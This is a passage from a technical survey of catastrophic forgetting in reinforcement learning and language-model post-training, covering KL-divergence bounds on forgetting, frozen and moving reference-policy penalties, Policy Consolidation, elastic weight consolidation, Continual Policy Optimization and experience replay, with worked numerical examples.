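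Zeng et al. and Luo et al. derived bounds specifically for old tasks. Luo et al. consider a language model that writes an answer of up to H tokens and receives one reward at the end. They treat the whole answer as a single draw from a distribution, so the expected reward can change by at most B times the total variation between the old and new distributions over answers, where B is the range of the reward. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most √(KL/2). The KL between whole answers is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over text that the old model writes, so with a mean of k per token it equals Hk. The loss is therefore at most B√(Hk/2). This bound doesn't involve advantages, and it grows only with the square root of the answer's length.

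| Bound | What it limits | Where it measures the KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | error of the surrogate | worst state | 4γM · k_max / (1 − γ)² |
| Achiam and colleagues | error of the surrogate | average over the old policy's visits | γε · √(2k) / (1 − γ)² |
| Zeng and colleagues | change in old return | average over the old policy's visits on the old task | 2γM · √(2k) / (1 − γ)² |
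| Luo and colleagues | change in old reward | average over tokens the old model writes for old prompts | B · √(Hk/2) |

Schulman et al. and Luo et al. compute the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, and the other two compute it in the opposite order. Pinsker's inequality holds for both orders because total variation is symmetric, but the two KL values can differ a lot.

### Testing the CRL-VLA theorem

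Theorem 4.1 of Zeng and colleagues has one half for the old task and one for the new:

|J_old(π_new) − J_old(π_old)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · M_old · D_old

J_new(π_new) − J_new(π_old) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · M_new · D_new

D_old is the D from the derivation above. D_new is the same quantity computed on the states the new policy visits on the new task.

The old-task half can't hold for every γ. At γ = 0 its right side is zero, which would mean that no policy change could reduce the return on a one-step old task. But when the two-action agent goes from picking A 99% of the time to 1%, its old-task return falls by 0.98. The error arises because the proof splits the loss into an action term and a visitation term, as above, but bounds only the visitation term and omits the action term.

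The missing term often does no harm, because the proof is loose elsewhere. It replaces √(k/2) with D, which is twice as large. This leaves slack of γMD/(1 − γ)². The omitted action term is at most MD/(1 − γ), so the slack covers it whenever γ is at least 1/2, which includes the values near 0.99 common in robotics.

The theorem is false for small γ, including values above zero. Suppose a choice between A (reward 1) and B (reward 0) repeats forever with γ = 0.2. The old policy picks A 50% of the time and the new one 40%, so the return falls by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. With M = 0.5 and D = 0.20, the theorem limits the fall to 0.063, while the bound MD/(1 − γ)² is 0.157. The same example contradicts the theorem for any γ below about one third. Neither this example nor the derivation shows whether the theorem holds for γ between one third and one half.

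The definition of M has a smaller problem. Zeng and colleagues take the largest advantage over only the state-action pairs that the *new* policy visits. Suppose that an agent with a one-step task picks the better action 90% of the time, and an update raises this to 100%, for a gain of 0.1. The only action it still takes has an advantage of 0.1 and D is 0.46, so the new-task half of the theorem limits the gain to 0.046, which is less than the actual gain. If M includes the abandoned action, the limit is 0.41 and the bound holds. A neural network with a softmax output never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so the problem doesn't arise for most practical policies.

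The new-task half, even when it is correct, only limits how large the gain can be. A policy can change a lot and learn nothing, or get worse, and still satisfy it. The bound can still be used to tell when a limit on policy change is too tight for a given gain. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, a gain of 50 on the new task requires D_new of at least 0.5, or a KL of at least 0.125 on the states the new policy visits.

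Zeng and colleagues also read the theorem as showing that stability and plasticity are "fundamentally coupled". The two inequalities don't prove this, because they only give upper bounds on the old loss and the new gain. Proving a trade-off would require a *lower* bound on the old loss for a given new gain. The two-action agent that sees the goal's label is a counterexample to any such general result, since it can switch to B on "new" and keep A on "old", with D_old = 0 and no old loss. When the agent can't see the label, the trade-off is real, but it arises because the two returns always sum to 1. A method that limits the change in every state alike also creates the coupling, because it restricts D_new along with D_old, but one could choose a different method.

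Their recommendation to reduce M_old deserves some caution too. M in the theorem is a property of the old task and the policies, and training a value network doesn't change it. A corollary instead bounds the *estimated* advantages, by

R_max + (1 + γ) · (V_max + ε_V)

where R_max is the largest reward, V_max is the largest value of the old policy and ε_V is the error of the value network. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a perfect value network brings this down to 200. But the true advantages can't exceed 100 anyway, because they are differences between returns that lie between 0 and 100. Better value estimates may well help training in other ways (the method does use them), but this corollary isn't a reason to expect less forgetting.

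### What the bounds permit in numbers

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, M = 1 and an old-task KL of 0.01, the same size as TRPO's usual limit, D is 0.141. The action term contributes about 14 to the bound and the visitation term 1,400, for a total of 1,414. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. M = 1 is also generous, because advantages in such a task could be up to 100 times larger.

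For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 5, D must be at most 0.0005 and the KL at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is 80,000 times smaller than TRPO's limit. Achiam and colleagues faced the same problem in their own setting. They describe the penalties in their theory as "quite steep" for γ close to 1, and their practical algorithm uses an ordinary trust region instead.

The bound is too pessimistic, but an update this small can still do serious damage. For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step on the main floor, where the old policy always stays. The robot can also enter a side aisle, but it can't leave once inside. The old policy would earn 1 per step there too if it ever went in. After an update, the robot enters the aisle with a probability of about 1% at each step, and once inside it always picks an action that earns 0.

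The old policy never visits the aisle, so the old-task KL reflects only the small change on the main floor and is 0.01 in TRPO's order. Entering the aisle has an advantage of 0, because the old policy would do just as well there, and the bad action inside has an advantage of −1, so M is 1, as assumed above. But the return falls from 100 to about 50. To keep the loss below 5, the KL in this example would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is much looser than 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ but still 19 times tighter than TRPO's limit.

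Much of the remaining gap comes from the method of proof. The argument of Luo and colleagues also works for discounted tasks, with one trick: imagine that the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, and that only the reward at the last step counts. The average of that last reward is (1 − γ)J. The chance of reaching step t is γ^t, so the KL between whole runs is k/(1 − γ). (The environment's own randomness cancels out, because it is the same for both policies.) If the rewards have a range of R, this gives

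|J(π_new) − J(π_old)| ≤ R/(1 − γ) · √( k / (2(1 − γ)) )

For k = 0.01, measured from the old policy to the new one, the bound is now 71 instead of 1,414. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 with this bound requires a KL of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. The aisle example shows that a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is not always enough to keep the loss that low, so no bound that uses only this average KL could raise the limit by much more than a factor of ten.

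If the limit holds in *every* state, |f(s)| is at most MD everywhere, and the lemma gives a loss of at most MD/(1 − γ) without any visitation term. With M = 1 and a KL of at most 0.01 in each state, the old return can fall by at most 14, and a KL of 0.00125 is enough to keep the loss below 5. Conservative policy iteration limits the loss in the same way, to at most αM/(1 − γ) for a mixing weight of α. However, the limit must also hold in states the old policy never visits, such as the aisle, and data from the old policy can't show whether it does.

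These bounds give no useful limit for tasks without discounting, where the agent runs indefinitely and the goal is a high average reward per step. Multiplying the basic bound by 1 − γ converts it to an average per step, but the result, MD/(1 − γ), still grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Average-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) makes this point about the result of Achiam and colleagues and derives a replacement that depends on how the states mix as the policy runs, or roughly how quickly the agent's state stops depending on where it started.

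The theory gives a more useful bound for text generation, but it still allows only small updates. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the mean KL is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, or 0.02 nats for the entire answer. At 0.002 nats per token, the bound reaches 1, the full range of the reward, and guarantees nothing.

Here the bound is close to the best possible. A model whose share of correct answers falls from 55% to 45% must have moved by a KL of at least 0.0201 nats per answer, and an update that changed only correctness could cause that fall with exactly this much KL. A fall from 90% to 80% needs at least 0.037 nats. Most updates to a language model also change its wording, and rephrasing a correct answer adds KL without reducing reward. The actual loss can therefore be much smaller than the bound, but we can't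 tell from the KL alone whether the phrasing or the answer changed.

### Current-task KL and old-task KL

All of these guarantees depend on old-task KL. Most algorithms limit current-task KL instead, which gives no guarantee about the old goal without an additional assumption.

For the two-action agent that sees the goal's label, for example, every state in the old task is labeled "old" and every state in the new task is labeled "new", so the tasks share no states. Suppose an update changes the answer on "old" from 99% A to 99% B and leaves the answers on "new" unchanged. The current-task KL is zero, so the update passes any limit on it, but the old return falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and the old-task KL is 4.5 nats. The limit permits this update but doesn't cause it. The danger comes from parameters shared between the tasks, and the damage then depends on how the network is built, which the current-task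 KL doesn't measure.

A limit on the current-task KL can also bound the old-task KL if the tasks overlap. If every state's share of visits on the old task is at most C times its share on the current task, both under the policy before the update, then the old-task KL is at most C times the current-task KL. With C = 10, a current-task limit of 0.01 guarantees an old-task KL of at most 0.1, and the bounds above apply with that value. Kakade and Langford use the same kind of ratio to turn a guarantee on the states their algorithm visits into one on the states the best policy visits. If the agent never reaches some old state during the new task, no finite C exists, which is always the case when the observation includes a task label.

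One could also assume that the network generalises smoothly from one state to another. Suppose every old state has a neighbour on the new task where the policy differs by a total variation of at most 0.05, both before and after the update. By the triangle inequality, the policy's change in the old state is then at most its change in the neighbouring state plus 0.1. But this assumption tends to fail where it matters most, when an agent has to behave very differently in two states that may look nearly identical, such as picking A on "old" and B on "new".

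For small updates, we can state the assumption in terms of parameters instead. Using the quadratic approximation, it requires that for every parameter change Δ,

Δᵀ F_old-task Δ ≤ C · Δᵀ F_current Δ

where the two Fisher matrices average over the states of the two tasks. In other words, nothing in the network can have a large effect on the old answers and a negligible effect on the new ones. Imagine a single parameter that affects the answer on "old" ten times as strongly as the answer on "new", with both answers starting from the same probabilities. C is then 100, so an update with a current-task KL of 0.0001 can produce an old-task KL of about 0.01. Nobody can check the inequality without data from the old task, and at that point one could simply measure the old-task KL.

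Luo and colleagues argue that current-task KL can prevent forgetting only when the two tasks' data are sufficiently close, and they base their Continual Policy Optimization method on KL measured on the old task. Other papers study the link between KL and forgetting experimentally. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL on the new task governs forgetting in language models, but acknowledges that there is no mechanistic account of why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and a KL from the initial model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which concerns continual training of language models, explicitly assumes the link in its theory and calls it "an empirical bridge", so its conclusions about forgetting hold only where that assumption does.

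A bound on forgetting can also come from changing what the agent optimises. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) bounds the drift of the old behaviour when training minimises the KL from the policy to a target distribution, in the order that GRPO uses. The target has to include the old behaviour explicitly, in the right proportion to the new, so the best policy keeps it. A reward for the new task alone does not provide such a target.

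## How small updates add up, and what a fixed reference policy changes

The drop in performance on an old goal depends on the total distance between the policies before and after training on the new goal. TRPO and PPO limit each update relative to the policy just before it, but they don't limit the total distance, which can keep growing over many updates.

### Speed and distance

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality. In any one state, the distance between the first and the last policy is at most the sum of the distances that the separate updates covered. If every update has a KL of at most δ in that state, Pinsker's inequality gives

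TV(π_0, π_n) ≤ n · √(δ/2)

With δ = 0.01, each update adds at most 0.071 to the total variation distance. After 15 updates the bound exceeds 1, the largest value this distance can take, so it no longer limits the distance.

KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so it can grow much faster than the sum of its parts. Suppose a robot draws its steering angle from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and a fixed spread σ. The KL between two such policies is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², so an update with KL δ moves the mean by σ√(2δ). If n updates all point the same way, the mean moves n times as far and

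KL(π_0 ‖ π_n) = n²δ

If a hundred updates of 0.01 nats each all move the policy's mean in the same direction, the KL divergence between the first and last policies is 100 nats. The mean ends 14 standard deviations from where it began, and the first policy would practically never choose the actions that the last one takes. If the updates pointed in random directions instead, the KL would average 1 nat, the sum of the individual updates' KLs.

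The two-action agent that can't see the goal's label drifts just as easily. TRPO uses the full KL limit at every update, however small the advantage. The first update raises B's probability from 1% to 3.1%, the tenth takes it past 50% and the twentieth takes it past 99%. The KLs of the twenty updates sum to 0.2 nats, but the KL from the first policy to the last is more than 4.5 nats, and the return on the old goal has fallen from 0.99 to below 0.01.

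In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) measured both the length of the path a policy took during training and its distance from where it started. The policy controlled a simulated robot arm. It had learned to hang up a tool by imitating demonstrations, and was then trained further with reinforcement learning to improve it. Distance was the root-mean-square change in the arm's actions over a fixed set of states from the demonstrations. With no limit, the path was about 1,400 units long and the policy ended 3.3 from its start. A bound on the change per episode cut the path to 80, but the policy still ended 2.3 away. A penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions allowed a longer path, 430, but kept the policy only about 1.1 from its start.

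In a second set of runs with a tighter bound of 0.01, every episode's update reached the limit. After 445 episodes, the policy was 1.00 from its start. Steps all in one direction would have taken it 4.45 away, and a random walk about 0.21. On another task, the policy was still moving away from its start late in the run. Staying close also reduced success on the tool task, which ended at 0.24 instead of 0.90 when Tang and colleagues added a strong pull towards the demonstrations to the same bound.

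Drift can also erase abilities when the task never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained language models on a fixed set of problems with a version of GRPO that clips every update but has no KL penalty. They recorded the best success rate the model had reached so far on each test problem. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, this best rate rose an average of 28.2 percentage points above the starting rate, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training.

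### A penalty for leaving a frozen policy

The alternative is to freeze a copy of the policy at the end of the old task and measure from that copy throughout the new one. For a task with a single step, the agent then solves

maximise E_π[ r(a) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_old)

where r is the new reward and λ is the price of one nat of distance. (Luo and colleagues use the same letter for the price of lost return on old tasks.) *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and its use in language models to 2019. GRPO's KL term has this form when its reference copy stays frozen.

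The best policy has a closed form. Define

π*(a) = π_old(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of π*(a) is ln π_old(a) + r(a)/λ − ln Z. Putting this into the definition of KL gives, for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_old) − E_π[ r(a) ]/λ + ln Z

Multiply by λ and rearrange:

E_π[ r(a) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_old) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

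The left side is the objective. On the right, λ ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the last KL term is zero at π* and positive for every other policy, so π* is the unique best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses the same identity to rewrite the penalised problem as matching a target distribution.

Unlike a limit on each update, this penalty caps the total distance. The agent could always have kept π_old, which costs nothing. A policy that does at least as well on the penalised objective must have gained at least λ · KL in reward. If rewards have a range of R, then

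KL(π ‖ π_old) ≤ R/λ

however many updates the training took. In the closed form, no action's probability can fall by more than a factor of e^(R/λ). Both guarantees apply only in states where the algorithm computes the penalty.

### No λ serves both goals

In the two-action example, the closed form multiplies B's old odds of 1 to 99 by e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so the odds become 7.4 to 99 and B's probability is about 7%. The table also gives the result for the opposite order of KL, which TRPO uses, from a formula in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The new return equals B's probability.

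| λ | B, with KL(new ‖ old) | Old return | B, with KL(old ‖ new) | Old return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.93 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 90% | 0.10 |

In GRPO's order, keeping an old return of 0.90 requires a λ of at least 0.42, and reaching a new return of 0.90 requires a λ of at most 0.147. No λ does both, because the two returns sum to 1 in a shared state and λ only sets how that total is split.

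Swapping the arguments of the KL can't create a good compromise either. With KL(old ‖ new), the agent moves early and then keeps some of the old behaviour, while with KL(new ‖ old), it moves late and then gives up almost all of it.

If the observation names the goal, the two goals no longer conflict, and most of the reason for the penalty disappears. With λ = 0.1, a policy that stores its answers in a lookup table and starts at 1% B under both labels earns 0.996 on "new" and keeps 0.99 on "old". With λ = 0.5, it still keeps 0.99 on "old" but earns only 0.07 on "new". In a neural network, a penalty computed only on "new" states would also miss any damage to "old" caused by changes to shared parameters.

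The same formula applies to a language model if we treat its whole answer as one action. With λ = 0.5, the optimal policy solves a problem 88% of the time if the reference model solves it half the time, but only 7% of the time if the reference solves it 1% of the time. The penalty therefore most restricts learning of new skills that the reference hardly has. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for either order of the KL divergence, the optimum always falls short of full correctness when the reference is imperfect. It proposes comparing only the distributions over correct answers, so that moving probability from wrong answers to right ones incurs no penalty.

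A frozen reference also can't protect anything the agent learned after the freeze. Shen and colleagues point this out for penalties on moving away from the model before reinforcement learning. On programming problems, where that model could already solve nearly everything in 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of this ability. On mathematics, where the starting model had more left to learn, the penalty made the model gain less ability and lose less, but it still lost more than when it kept practising its own past successes.

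Freezing the reference has a practical advantage, because its outputs on a fixed set of texts never change. *CFA* (2026) computes them once before training, stores them and removes the reference from memory. This adds about 11% to the time per training step, compared with 37% for GRPO with its usual KL penalty.

### Renewing the reference after each task

To protect new skills as well, the designer can replace the frozen copy at the end of every task. Each task then has its own cap of R/λ nats, measured from a different policy each time, but the sequence as a whole has no cap.

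Suppose five goals in a row all reward B in the shared state, with λ = 0.5 and a new reference after each. Every renewal multiplies B's odds by another factor of 7.4:

| Goals rewarding B so far | Probability of B | Return on the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

No single task moves the policy more than 0.42 nats from its reference. After five tasks, the result is the same as for one task with λ = 0.1.

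In general the exponents add. After K tasks with rewards r_1 to r_K, the policy is proportional to

π_0(a) · exp( [r_1(a) + … + r_K(a)] / λ )

which is also the policy that maximises the sum of all K rewards minus λ times the KL from the very first reference. So the earlier goals are still in there, with equal weight, and a later goal that rewarded A would cancel one of the five steps exactly. This memory is less useful than it sounds. It assumes that training reaches the optimum on every task, and a goal can only hold its ground if its reward outweighs all the others in the states they share.

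One could also keep every old reference policy and penalise the distance from each. With two frozen policies, equal penalty weights and no reward, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two references. If one reference picks A 99% of the time and the other picks B 99% of the time, the agent ends up choosing A or B with equal probability. Storage would also grow with the number of tasks.

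### References that move during a task

Recent work on language models renews the reference much more often, usually to speed up learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term came to dominate the objective as training went on and that the updates shrank. The closed form predicts this near the optimum, where the pulls of the reward and the reference balance. To fix it, the paper periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) copies the current model into the reference every fixed number of steps while training a model to shorten its reasoning.

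These resets loosen the cap in a predictable way. If the reward doesn't change, the optimum after i periods is the same as with a single frozen reference and a penalty weight of λ/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this result, but focuses on resets because they seem to steer training towards regions where a learned reward is more accurate. At the extreme, the reference changes at every update, and the penalty limits only how fast the policy changes. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) uses the closed form in this way, with the estimated return of each action in place of r(a).

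A smoother version lets the reference trail behind. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference's parameters after each step by

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

where η is just below 1. They derive how far the current parameters run ahead of the reference, assuming that the reward gradient and the Fisher matrix change slowly. In one direction of parameter space, let c be the learning rate times the penalty weight times the Fisher matrix's value in that direction. If the gradient stays constant, the gap settles at a fixed size, and from then on the policy moves at

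(1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

of its unpenalised speed. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.04, it moves at a fifth of that speed. With η = 1 the reference is frozen and the speed falls to zero, so the total distance is limited. For any η below 1, the policy keeps moving for as long as the gradient pushes it. (If c exceeds 1 + η, the gap oscillates with growing size and training becomes unstable.)

In Zhang and Ba's experiments, replacing GRPO's frozen reference with a moving one raised accuracy on olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, the average rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. The moving reference also helped when the model had 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, which suggests that the model hadn't narrowed to a few methods. But they didn't test an earlier task, so we don't know whether a moving reference causes more forgetting than a frozen one. The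 speed formula suggests that it would in a long enough run. Liu and colleagues average over several recent snapshots of the policy instead, but these all come from the current round of PPO, which is too recent for them to preserve an old goal.

### Policy Consolidation: references of several ages

The best-known attempt to combine fast and slow references is *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019). It starts from a model of synapses that Benna and Fusi published in 2016, which pictures a memory as a chain of connected beakers. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the current strength of a connection. Liquid flows through narrower and narrower tubes into wider and wider beakers, so the levels in the deep beakers change slowly and keep a record of old levels. Liquid also flows back, which pulls the first level towards its past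 values.

Kaplanis and colleagues had earlier attached such a chain to every parameter of a reinforcement learning agent. This method penalises distance between parameters, which is a poor measure of how much the agent's behaviour has changed. In 2019 they instead made each beaker in the chain a complete policy network and measured the distance between neighbouring networks with KL divergence.

The agent acts with the first of eight networks, and only that network follows the reward gradient. Network k pays a KL penalty for moving away from its own previous version, with weight

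β_k = 0.5 · 4^(k−1)

so the weight is 0.5 for the first network and 8,192 for the last. Each network also pays for differing from the previous versions of its neighbours in the chain. Old behaviour passes down the chain and then back up into the acting network, and the method never needs to know when the task has changed. No network in the chain is frozen, though, so even the deepest one gradually follows the agent.

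In the main experiment, Kaplanis and colleagues trained a simulated robot on two similar tasks, switching between them every million steps for 20 million steps without telling the agent which task it was on. They compared their agent with the clipped, fixed-penalty and adaptive-penalty versions of PPO at several settings, with three runs of each. In one of the three task pairs, the robot was a humanoid with small legs in one task and big legs in the other. None of the PPO agents learned both humanoid tasks, while the consolidated agent's reward kept rising on each. The consolidated agent also did better on average over the three pairs. When trained on a single task for 20 or 50 million steps, it matched or beat PPO on every task.

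Simulated ants then trained by wrestling the latest copies of themselves. At the end of training, the consolidated agent beat almost all of its earlier versions, but PPO agents with weak KL penalties lost to many of theirs. Stronger penalties on each update (weights of 2 and 5) largely prevented this forgetting, but those agents were worse than the consolidated one at every stage. The consolidated agent learned slowly at first, probably because all eight networks started as copies of the same untrained policy and kept the agent close to it.

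Two further tests give evidence about where the memory was. Reducing the ratio between successive weights from 4 to 2 or √2, which cuts the last weight from 8,192 to 64 or about 6, damaged retention far more than using fewer networks over the same range. The slowest reference therefore mattered most. But when Kaplanis and colleagues ran the hidden networks as policies on one of the humanoid tasks, all of them, including the deepest, got worse soon after training switched to the other task. The acting network outperformed them at almost all times.

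Their explanation is that the method matches action probabilities one step at a time rather than matching whole runs. Every KL in the chain is also averaged over the states the acting network currently visits, so after a task switch, even a huge penalty on the deep networks covers only the new task's states. With much faster switching, the agent did worse and struggled to handle both tasks, possibly because one network without a task label couldn't represent both policies.

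The experiments compared consolidation only with PPO, not with other methods for reducing forgetting. A 2026 follow-up, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, again used chains of parameters, this time for successor features, which are predictions of what the agent will encounter, kept separate from the reward. On a simulated humanoid, this agent outperformed standard agents with more parameters, including versions with other protections against forgetting, so the chain's extra storage doesn't explain its advantage.

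## Protecting old behaviour by measuring change on old tasks

After a task switch, even the largest penalties in Policy Consolidation applied only to states from the new task. The bounds on forgetting depend on the old-task KL, which an agent can compute only if it has states from the old task and the old policy's action probabilities in them. Some methods store both. Others store no data and penalise a substitute for the old-task KL, usually how far the network's parameters move. On the same sequence of robot tasks, each approach did far better in one study than in another.

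### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues published the best-known parameter penalty, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), in 2017. When an old task ends, the method saves the parameters θ_old and an importance F_k for each parameter k. During the next task it adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) · Σ F_k · (θ_k − θ_old,k)²

F_k is the k-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, computed on the old task's data. After computing these entries, the agent can delete the old data.

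This penalty is a quadratic approximation to the old-task KL, as Luo and colleagues show for models that generate text. Let K(θ) be the KL from the old policy to the policy with parameters θ, averaged over old-task states. The approximation that TRPO uses for a single update then gives

K(θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_old)ᵀ F (θ − θ_old)

Here F averages over old-task states and the centre stays at the policy from the end of the old task, whereas in TRPO F averages over the current task's states and the centre moves with the policy. Keeping only the diagonal of F gives the EWC penalty.

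The approximation is accurate only near the old parameters. For example, the two-action policy with a single parameter picks A 99% of the time and has F = 0.0099. If the parameter is lowered by 0.5, the estimated KL is 0.0012 nats and the true value is 0.0015. If the policy moves to an even split, the estimate is 0.10 nats and the true value is 0.64. If it moves to 99% B, the estimate is 0.42 nats and the true value is 4.5.

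The error also grows with the old policy's certainty. If the old policy had picked A 99.9% of the time, the estimated change for a move to an even split would be 0.024 nats, while the true value is 0.69. So the penalty most underestimates damage to the behaviour the agent learned most thoroughly.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries can make the estimated KL too small or too large. Suppose 1,000 parameters affect the policy only through their sum. If all of them rise by the same small amount, the full matrix gives a KL 1,000 times larger than the diagonal does. If half of them rise and half fall by that amount, the policy doesn't change, but the diagonal penalty is as large as before.

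With several old tasks, the penalty has one term for each. In *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026) rewrite it as a trust region, which requires the sum of the quadratic distances from all the old solutions to stay below a fixed radius. If the new task's solution lies far outside that region, a large λ prevents the policy from learning the new task, and a small λ lets it forget the old ones. This can happen even when other parameters, far from all the old solutions, would work well for every task.

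### Protecting the parameters that moved most

EWC needs extra gradient computations on old-task data at the end of each task, which is awkward when a model has billions of parameters spread over many processors. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), from Luo and colleagues, replaces F_k with how far parameter k moved during the old task, a quantity that training produces anyway.

After each task, CPO ranks the parameters by movement within each weight matrix. It adds the top 2.5% of each matrix (10% in the smallest model) to a protected set S, which never shrinks. On the next task it minimises

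RL loss + (λ/|S|) · Σ |θ_k − θ_prev,k|, summed over k in S

where θ_prev is the model at the end of the preceding task and λ is 100. CPO stores only that model and a record of which parameters it protects. The RL loss comes from GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a relative of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's.

The argument for using movement starts from plain gradient descent. Each update to parameter k is proportional to the advantage times the derivative of the log-probability, and F_k is the average square of that derivative. Parameters with a large F_k therefore tend to move further. Under the assumption that the policy and its statistics barely change during the task, Luo and colleagues prove that the expected squared movement is proportional to C_k · F_k, where

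C_k = N² ρ_k² + N (q_k − ρ_k²)

N is the number of updates, ρ_k measures how consistently they push the parameter one way, and q_k is 1 if the size of the advantage is unrelated to the derivative. Ranking parameters by movement gives the same order as ranking them by F_k only if C_k is similar across parameters, which it may not be. With N = 600 and q_k = 1, C_k is about 4,200 for a parameter with ρ_k = 0.1 and 600 for one with ρ_k = 0. If both have the same F_k, the first parameter moves 2.6 times as far.

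The experiments also used a different optimiser from the proof. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's gradient size, so a large gradient doesn't by itself produce a large movement. What remains is mostly the consistency of the push. That may still be a useful sign of which parameters a task relied on, but it isn't the Fisher matrix. An ablation (a comparison that changes one component at a time) is better evidence for the method than the proof. Luo and colleagues ran it with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on a sequence of five recent reasoning tasks:

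| Variant | Mean accuracy right after training on each task | Mean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO, no protection (best baseline) | 70.07% | 55.93% |
| Random protected set, L1 penalty | 69.22% | 56.15% |
| Most-moved parameters, L2 penalty | 69.68% | 57.36% |
| Most-moved parameters, L1 penalty (CPO) | 69.73% | 67.32% |

The *L1 penalty* is the sum of absolute movements in the formula above, and the *L2 penalty* sums the squared movements instead. CPO learned new tasks as well as GSPO, so its extra 11 points at the end come entirely from retaining old tasks better. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gained almost nothing, so it matters which parameters CPO protects.

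The shape of the penalty matters as much. Suppose the new task pulls a protected parameter with force g. An L2 penalty of strength c pushes back in proportion to the distance moved, so the parameter settles a distance g/c from its old value, which is never exactly zero. An L1 penalty pushes back with constant force c, so the parameter doesn't move unless g exceeds c. The movement maps in the study fit this account, since many protected parameters shifted a little under L2 and most stayed in place under L1. Luo and colleagues report only one strength for L2, though, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

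They also tested whether CPO limits the quantity it is meant to replace, which is the policy's change on earlier tasks. They stored queries from each earlier task, generated answers with the policy saved at the end of that task, and measured the KL divergence from that policy to the current one. The divergence was much lower under CPO than under GSPO, and the difference was clearer in the later stages.

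More than half of the gain came from one task, finding a path through a grid-like map, where CPO's final accuracy was 73.7% against 43.2% for GSPO. In the 2-billion-parameter model, CPO ended only four points ahead overall (53.8% against 49.9%), and its navigation score was barely better than GSPO's (23.7% against 20.6%). The design has gaps that could matter more in longer sequences. Most parameters remain free to move, and some of them may affect old answers. Because the penalty divides by the size of S, the pull on each protected parameter can weaken by up to a factor of four between the second task and the fifth. The reference is always the latest model, so protected parameters can drift a little further with every task.

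### Replaying and cloning old experience

An agent with enough storage can keep the states, actions, rewards and next states from old tasks. *Replay* mixes this experience into training on the new task. *Cloning* also stores the old policy's action probabilities in those states and penalises the KL divergence between them and the current policy's. Cloning comes closest to computing the old-task KL itself.

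CLEAR, which Rolnick and colleagues published in 2019, draws about half of its training data from storage and uses a cloning term to pull the policy towards the probabilities recorded when the data were collected. In *Replay-enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that the evidence for CLEAR came only from tasks with similar reward scales. They ran a harsher test on the robot benchmark Continual World, training an agent on every ordered pair of its ten tasks for a million steps per task and replaying all the data from the first task during the second.

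The average final success rate was 0.87 on the first task but 0.44 on the second, where it was zero in 31 of the 100 pairs. The low success on the second task was caused by the *critic*, the network that estimates the value of each action and from which the policy learns. After a million steps the old task yields large values, while the new task's first rewards are small, so the old task's errors dominate the critic's training. On one failing pair, giving each task its own critic raised success on the second task from 0 to 0.93, while giving each task its own policy network but keeping the critic shared left it at 0.

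Replay also caused some forgetting. The success rate on the first task fell by more than 0.1 in 13 pairs, and by 0.32 in the worst one. An agent that learns only from stored data can overestimate actions that the data don't cover, and it can't try them to check.

Zhang and colleagues' method, RECALL, addresses each problem separately. It rescales the critic's targets for each task, so that all tasks influence training similarly, and adds a cloning term to the policy's loss. On the same 100 pairs, average success was 0.91 on the first task and 0.85 on the second. In longer sequences, rescaling contributed more than cloning. Cloning with rescaling helped on all eight sequences, but cloning alone helped on some and hurt on others.

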